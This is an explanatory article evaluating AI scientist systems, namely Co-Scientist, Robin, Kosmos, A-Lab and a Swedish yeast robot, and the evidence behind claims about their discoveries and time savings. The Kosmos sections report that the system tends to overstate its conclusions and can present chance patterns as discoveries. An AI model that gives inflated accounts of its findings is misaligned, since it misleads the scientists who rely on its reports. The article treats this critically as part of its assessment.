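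One strength of the test is that, if the answer was unpublished, the system could not have copied it from its training data or the web. Levey lists "private documents submitted manually" among the system's sources, but *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that the researchers withheld their unpublished results. But the people who wrote the question knew the answer, and a well-chosen question can rule out many wrong hypotheses. One success also doesn't show how reliable the system is. To measure that, researchers would need to collect many unpublished findings from different laboratories, have people who did not know the answers write the questions, and count how often the system ranked the right answer first.

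Much of the ten years went into experiments, including those behind the 2023 paper that Co-Scientist used, and only the experiments established that its answer was right. The test therefore does not show that the system did ten years of work in two days. Costa has made the more modest claim that if a discovery is a 100-metre race, an AI assistant might let scientists start from the 30-metre mark.

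### How Robin works

Robin (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) covers more of a study than Co-Scientist does. It uses three agents: Crow writes short summaries of the literature, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses experimental data by writing and running code. When a user enters the name of a disease, Robin uses Crow to research it, proposes ten mechanisms that might cause it, and finds a laboratory test for each. A language model compares the options two at a time, and Robin adopts the top-ranked one. It then proposes 30 drugs, has Falcon evaluate each, and ranks them in the same way.

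To make the judge agree with scientists, FutureHouse had experts compare pairs of Robin's proposals, and another model used their choices to write the judge's instructions. On average, about seven of the judge's top ten candidates were also in the experts' top ten, more than double what would be expected by chance. When shown the same pair twice, the judge picked the same winner 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. The judge thus imitates expert preferences fairly well, but this does not show that either the judge or the experts would pick drugs that work.

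Robin began as a set of agents that chose their own next steps. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always used its tools in the same order, so they replaced the agents with a fixed program that calls the models in sequence. Scientists then do the bench work and upload the data, with instructions on what kind of analysis to run. Finch's choices vary from run to run, so it can analyse the same data ten times independently, and Robin then looks for conclusions that the analyses share.

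### Ripasudil and macular degeneration

FutureHouse tested Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally clears waste from the light-sensing cells by engulfing it, but does this less well in the disease. After reviewing the literature, Robin proposed looking for drugs that make these cells engulf more waste.

According to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), the *Nature* version reports that Robin read 551 papers in about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours for a person. That estimate allows about an hour per paper, but a specialist would probably skim or skip most of them. The rest of the project did not speed up to match. Each round of tests in the preprint required cells that took more than a week to grow.

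In the first round, FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five candidates. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of light-sensing cells, but the scientists used fluorescent beads because they were easier to get. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, was one drug that worked. Robin then proposed measuring how the drug changed the activity of the cells' genes. Finch found that activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. The increase may be a new lead, since the disease involves problems with handling fats, but it does not show that the pump causes the improvement.

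Robin also proposed a second set of drugs, and the scientists tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data put the increase at 1.75-fold. Clinical Laboratory International reports that human analysts confirmed Finch's conclusions, but in the preprint the two analyses agree only that the drug worked.

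Ghareeb and colleagues present the step from Y-27632 to ripasudil as evidence that Robin improves its hypotheses as results come in. But they used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the difference in results may come from the dose. They acknowledge in the preprint that a proper comparison would need more doses and longer exposure.

The preprint used cells from a standard laboratory line. The *Nature* version adds a test in primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue (Ghareeb 2026, *Robin*). This makes the finding more credible, because cell lines can behave differently from the tissue they stand in for. Nobody has yet shown that the drug helps patients with dry macular degeneration.

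FutureHouse claimed in the preprint that Robin was the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new therapeutic candidate. It also called the approach "semi-autonomous", which is more accurate. People chose the disease, selected and ran the experiments, changed the test material and did the first stage of processing the gene data. Finch depended heavily on specialists to tell it what analysis to perform. Robin did produce the hypotheses and the analyses in the main text, which is a large share of the intellectual work in such a study.

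### Was the drug a new idea?

FutureHouse says that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration. Other researchers had suggested them for the wet form, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. Robin's literature search had found a paper showing that Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor, increased engulfing by retinal cells from human donors. Robin connected this paper with evidence that engulfing fails in the disease. Ripasudil was then a fairly natural next choice, because it blocks the same enzyme and is already used as an eye drug.

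When people on Twitter called the idea obvious in retrospect, Andrew White of FutureHouse replied that this meant they believed it, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. His team conceded that the result was not a "move 37", the startling move that the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016. Like the gene-transfer answer, the result combined already published findings.

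Such combinations can still be valuable. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug whose mechanism was well understood by 2010. The same mechanism means it can protect hearing, but researchers discovered this only a decade later, by screening many drugs. If the literature contains many useful but unnoticed connections, a system that reads hundreds of papers in half an hour could find some of them earlier. Most would be of the kind in both *Nature* papers, which Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) described as "largely straightforward hypotheses" that a certain drug will work for a certain disease.

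Co-Scientist has produced at least one less obvious suggestion. Dewpoint Therapeutics, a drug company, was looking for ways to dissolve droplet-like clusters of molecules inside cells. According to 张, the system instead proposed sticking the clusters together so that the cell could no longer read MYC, a gene involved in many cancers. The researchers found the idea conceptually attractive, though this is a judgement of the proposal rather than an experimental result.

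### From proposal to experiment

Even a good hypothesis has to be tested with an experiment that works. Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, told Science and Technology Daily that AI-written protocols often look complete but are unreliable in practice. He compared them to a soufflé recipe in the hands of an inexperienced cook. Someone with practical skill still has to notice what the instructions leave out and work out why an attempt failed.

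Robin fits this description, since it writes outlines of experiments but not protocols precise enough to follow at the bench. Its successor, Kosmos, concentrates on analysing data and reading papers. The two *Nature* papers call for closer links to automated laboratories and better access to negative and unpublished results, according to Clinical Laboratory International. The lack of access to these results may be just as hard to fix, because a system that learns from journals has data mostly on experiments that worked and can easily propose one that another laboratory has already tried without success.

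## Edison's Kosmos and the companies building robotic laboratories

Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025. A scientist gives it a research objective and an existing dataset, and it looks for discoveries in the data. People run the experiments, so Kosmos does not depend on AI-written protocols, but it can support a new idea only with evidence from existing data and papers.

### How Kosmos works

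A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for long enough loses track of what it has found. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works around this limit by keeping a shared, structured record of its findings, called a world model. In each cycle, Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel, with some agents writing and running analysis code and others searching the literature. It adds summaries of the results to the record, then uses the record to choose the next cycle's tasks.

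A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, the agents read about 1,500 papers and write about 42,000 lines of code. Kosmos then writes three or four reports in which every statement links to a paper or to the code behind it. These links make claims easier to check, but they do not show that Kosmos chose the right analysis.

The 2025 version of Kosmos could handle only about 5 gigabytes of data, did poorly with raw images and sequencing files, and did not let scientists intervene during a run. The direction it took depended on how they worded the objective, and repeated runs could lead to different discoveries. For three of the seven discoveries Edison announced, preliminary runs had produced different results depending on how people prepared the data.

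### How accurate are the reports?

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them without seeing Kosmos's code or citations. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The paper gives percentages, and only one set of counts fits them:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
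|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

If the 102 statements were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure of 79.4% would be roughly 72% to 87%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the statements came from only three reports, and those in the same report may share mistakes. The figure for interpretation is much less certain because it is based on 19 statements, which give an interval of about 36% to 80%.

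A scientific conclusion usually rests on several statements. If it depends on five, each has a 79.4% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is about 32% (0.794⁵). But the errors may not be independent, because one coding mistake can spoil several statements that rely on the same analysis. This concentrates the errors in fewer conclusions. If the five statements were always right or wrong together, the chance that all five are right would be 79%.

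A typical run produces three or four accounts of discoveries, each containing about 25 claims. At the measured error rate, about five claims in each account would be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can reliably tell which claims are accurate, new and important, so experts have to spend considerable time finding the valuable ones. They also warn that Kosmos tends to overstate its conclusions and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. The accuracy test did not measure whether the analyses were worth doing.

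### Six months of work in a day

Edison claims that Kosmos can do in a day what would take a scientist six months. The six-month figure comes from a poll of early users, described in the launch announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025). Seven scientists supplied research objectives, Edison ran Kosmos on them, and the scientists estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 months.

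Rodriques and Hinks concede that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks. The first is arithmetic. They allow 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each data analysis, of which an average run performs 166:

(1,500 × 0.25 hours) + (166 × 2 hours) = 707 hours

This comes to 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. Reading accounts for more than half of the total, although few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If a specialist needed to read only 100, the total would fall to about two months. It also includes unproductive work, and Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often goes down "rabbit holes".

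The second check uses three findings that human scientists had already made and Kosmos reproduced. Each took the scientists about four months. This is better evidence because it involves real projects, but Edison does not know what share of their time the scientists spent on each project. The people who chose the datasets also knew that each contained a publishable finding, which a scientist starting with new data can't know.

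These estimates leave out collecting and preparing the data, checking the reports and testing the conclusions in a laboratory, so none of them measures the time saved on a whole project. Edison also says it often runs Kosmos several times on the same objective. The evidence makes it plausible that a run can replace months of analysis in favourable cases, but it does not establish an average saving of six months per project.

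The users also estimated that a 20-cycle run was equivalent to only about twice as much human time as a five-cycle run. Rodriques and Hinks expect that very long runs might eventually become less valuable, because Kosmos is more likely to pursue spurious correlations the longer it works.

### The seven discoveries

Edison announced seven discoveries and described four as new contributions to the scientific literature. The technical paper sorts them more finely:

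| Subject | What Kosmos reported | Relation to human work |
|---|---|---|
| Brain cooling in mice | Cells recycle the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reproduced a then-unpublished finding |
| Solar cells | Humidity during heating largely determines performance | Reproduced a recent preprint |
| Wiring of neurons | The same mathematical patterns recur across species | Reproduced an earlier preprint |
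| Heart scarring | The enzyme SOD2 may protect against it | Added support to an existing finding |
| Type 2 diabetes | A possible mechanism for a protective genetic variant | Added support to an existing finding |
| Alzheimer's disease | A way to work out the order of changes in neurons | New use of a standard statistical method |
| Ageing neurons | A possible reason why some are vulnerable | New finding, according to Edison |

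The reproductions show that Kosmos can do competent analyses in unrelated fields. In the brain-cooling study, nine of its top 15 molecules were also in the human team's top 15. In the solar-cell study, Kosmos went further than the preprint and found that the cells' current fell steadily as solvent vapour increased, which the researchers later confirmed. The neuron study is weaker evidence because the preprint was already online and the models might have seen it in training. Edison repeated the run with older models and got the same main results.

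It is debatable whether the SOD2 result counts as a discovery. Kosmos used Mendelian randomisation, a method that relies on people inheriting genetic variants at random. If people with variants that raise the level of a protein also tend to have less scarring, the protein may protect against it. But an unpublished human analysis of the same data had also ranked SOD2 first. Each analysis identified 32 proteins, 31 of them the same, and Edison had told Kosmos which software packages to use. Earlier research had linked SOD2 to scarring in mice and found a correlation in people.

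Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches and regulates SOD2. Mitchener and colleagues checked prediction databases and found no such site at that position. The mechanism is therefore the least secure part of the account, as well as the most original, though the statistical result is credible support for an existing idea. The diabetes mechanism is similarly weak, because Kosmos tested five genes against several databases and relied on a link that was only just significant (p = 0.042).

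The ageing result has the strongest claim to be new. Kosmos compared vulnerable neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage begins, with more resilient ones elsewhere in mouse brains. It found that the vulnerable neurons' genes for flippases, enzymes that keep certain fats on the inner side of a cell's membrane, became less active with age. When one of these fats appears on the outside, it signals the brain's immune cells to engulf the neuron. The scientists who produced the data had not identified this possible explanation for the neurons' vulnerability.

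The researchers found the same pattern in another team's data and a similar one in human brains at an early stage of Alzheimer's disease, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. But the data measure gene activity, and they do not show that the fat reaches the surface or that immune cells remove the neurons for this reason. Edison said at launch that wet-lab tests were under way.

### What outsiders found

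*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) tested Kosmos's hypotheses on three problems in radiation biology. It compared each hypothesis with a null model, which shows how well randomly chosen genes predict the outcome. If random genes predict it as well as the genes Kosmos chose, Kosmos's choice carries no special information.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps prevent cancer. The data showed a weak relationship in the opposite direction, and 76% of random gene sets produced a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the hypothesis false, but "unsupported" would be safer because the data covered only four cell lines. With four, the rankings by gene activity and by p53 response would match perfectly or be perfectly reversed by chance one time in 12.

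For the second problem, Kosmos proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. OGT did no better than many random genes, but CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat considered CDO1 well supported, but they used the same 16 cell lines as Kosmos. A search through thousands of genes usually finds a few with correlations this strong, so CDO1 needs a test on new data.

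The third hypothesis was that the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer will return after treatment. In data from 248 patients, the 12-gene score ranked pairs of patients correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fewer than 2% of random 12-gene scores ranked patients at least as accurately, but 37% had at least as large an estimated effect on risk. Nusrat and Nusrat called this result plausible but uncertain. Three problems are too few to estimate a success rate, but the audit shows that Kosmos can present a chance pattern as a discovery.

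Philine Guckelberger, a molecular geneticist at Stanford University, had a more encouraging experience. According to 张, she gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows, and it ignored a column that distinguished two kinds of DNA region. After she corrected it, it found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed. The useful result depended on a specialist recognising that the first analysis had left out an essential distinction.

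Edison has since made such corrections easier. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version that discusses its approach with users, responds to feedback and writes its own code instead of choosing among specialised tools. The old version worked from a single prompt, and a question about taking two allergy pills in a day could lead it to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug. The accuracy test and the audit both used the old version, so the current error rate could be quite different.

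Edison launched Kosmos at $200 per run, a price it described as heavily discounted, and gave academics some free use. Edison now does most of its business with drug companies, which can run the system on their own computers with their confidential data. Edison announced a partnership with Incyte in May 2026 and an agreement with Pfizer in October. These deals are good evidence of demand, but a company may pay for a system that is often wrong if an occasional good lead is worth enough.

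### Closing the loop with robots

An autonomous laboratory runs experiments, which Kosmos does not, in a loop where software uses each measurement to choose the next experiment. The solar-cell data that Edison gave to Kosmos came from a loop of this kind. The researchers had built equipment that controlled temperature, humidity and solvent vapour, and they used Bayesian optimisation to choose the settings. In this method, a statistical model predicts the result of each untried combination and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. The software then picks a combination that looks promising or whose result would greatly improve the model's predictions.

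Such a loop works best when people have already decided what to vary and what to measure. It is much harder to close in biomedicine, where each test gives only part of the answer. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientists, but that the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". She proposes that scientists choose which experiments to pursue while AI keeps reviewing the hypotheses as results arrive.

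Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into closing this loop. Lila Sciences had raised about $550 million by October 2025. At its public launch in March 2025, the company said its platform had already produced hundreds of new antibodies and other molecules that bind to medical targets, as well as catalysts for making hydrogen and materials for capturing carbon. Periodic Labs launched in September 2025 with $300 million. Its founders are Liam Fedus, previously at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, previously at Google DeepMind. One of its goals is to find materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than today's superconductors.

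These sums reflect investors' expectations, and Lila's list is what the company believes it has achieved. Outside scientists need a material's recipe and measurements to judge whether it is new and useful. They had both for A-Lab, an academic project on which Cubuk was a co-author.

### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, its builders, led by the materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder, reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from computer predictions of stable materials. Software trained on published recipes proposed ingredients and temperatures, and robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products with X-rays.

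Each crystal structure scatters X-rays in a characteristic pattern. Machine-learning software compared the measured pattern with the predicted one and estimated how much of the target the sample contained. If the target made up less than half of the sample, another program proposed a different recipe. The laboratory ran the full loop with little human help, although people had built it, selected the pool of targets and defined success.

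In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues examined A-Lab's reported products one by one and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One problem they found was that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable and in some cases fit the data poorly.

The other main problem was that the predictions did not account for disorder. They assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share positions at random. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can be hard to tell apart, and the software accepted patterns that roughly matched the predicted structure. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues concluded that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew.

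Ceder's team defended the work, acknowledging that a person could analyse the X-ray data better but saying the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robotics, since the system did plan and carry out hundreds of syntheses, but not of the claim of dozens of new materials, which drew much of the attention. *Nature* later corrected the paper but did not retract it.

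Interpretation was the weakest step, as in Kosmos's accuracy test. Misinterpreting a result does more damage in an autonomous laboratory, because the software uses its interpretation of one result to choose the next experiment. If it wrongly records a success, it will stop searching for the right recipe, and faster robots will only produce more such errors.

### A robot scientist for yeast

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, an older robot scientist designed for drug discovery, according to Wik's *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (2026). In research on brewer's yeast, the system identified biological questions, recommended experiments and evaluated the results. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an ‘AI scientist’* (2026) says the system designs and runs its own experiments,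 and the university says it needed minimal human intervention.

Yeast is a good subject for such a system because it is cheap, grows quickly and is easy for robots to handle. The idea also began with yeast in 2009, when Eve's predecessor, Adam, formed and tested hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes. Adam worked from a formal model of yeast metabolism that people had written for it, while a language model can draw on the scientific literature and propose a wider range of questions.
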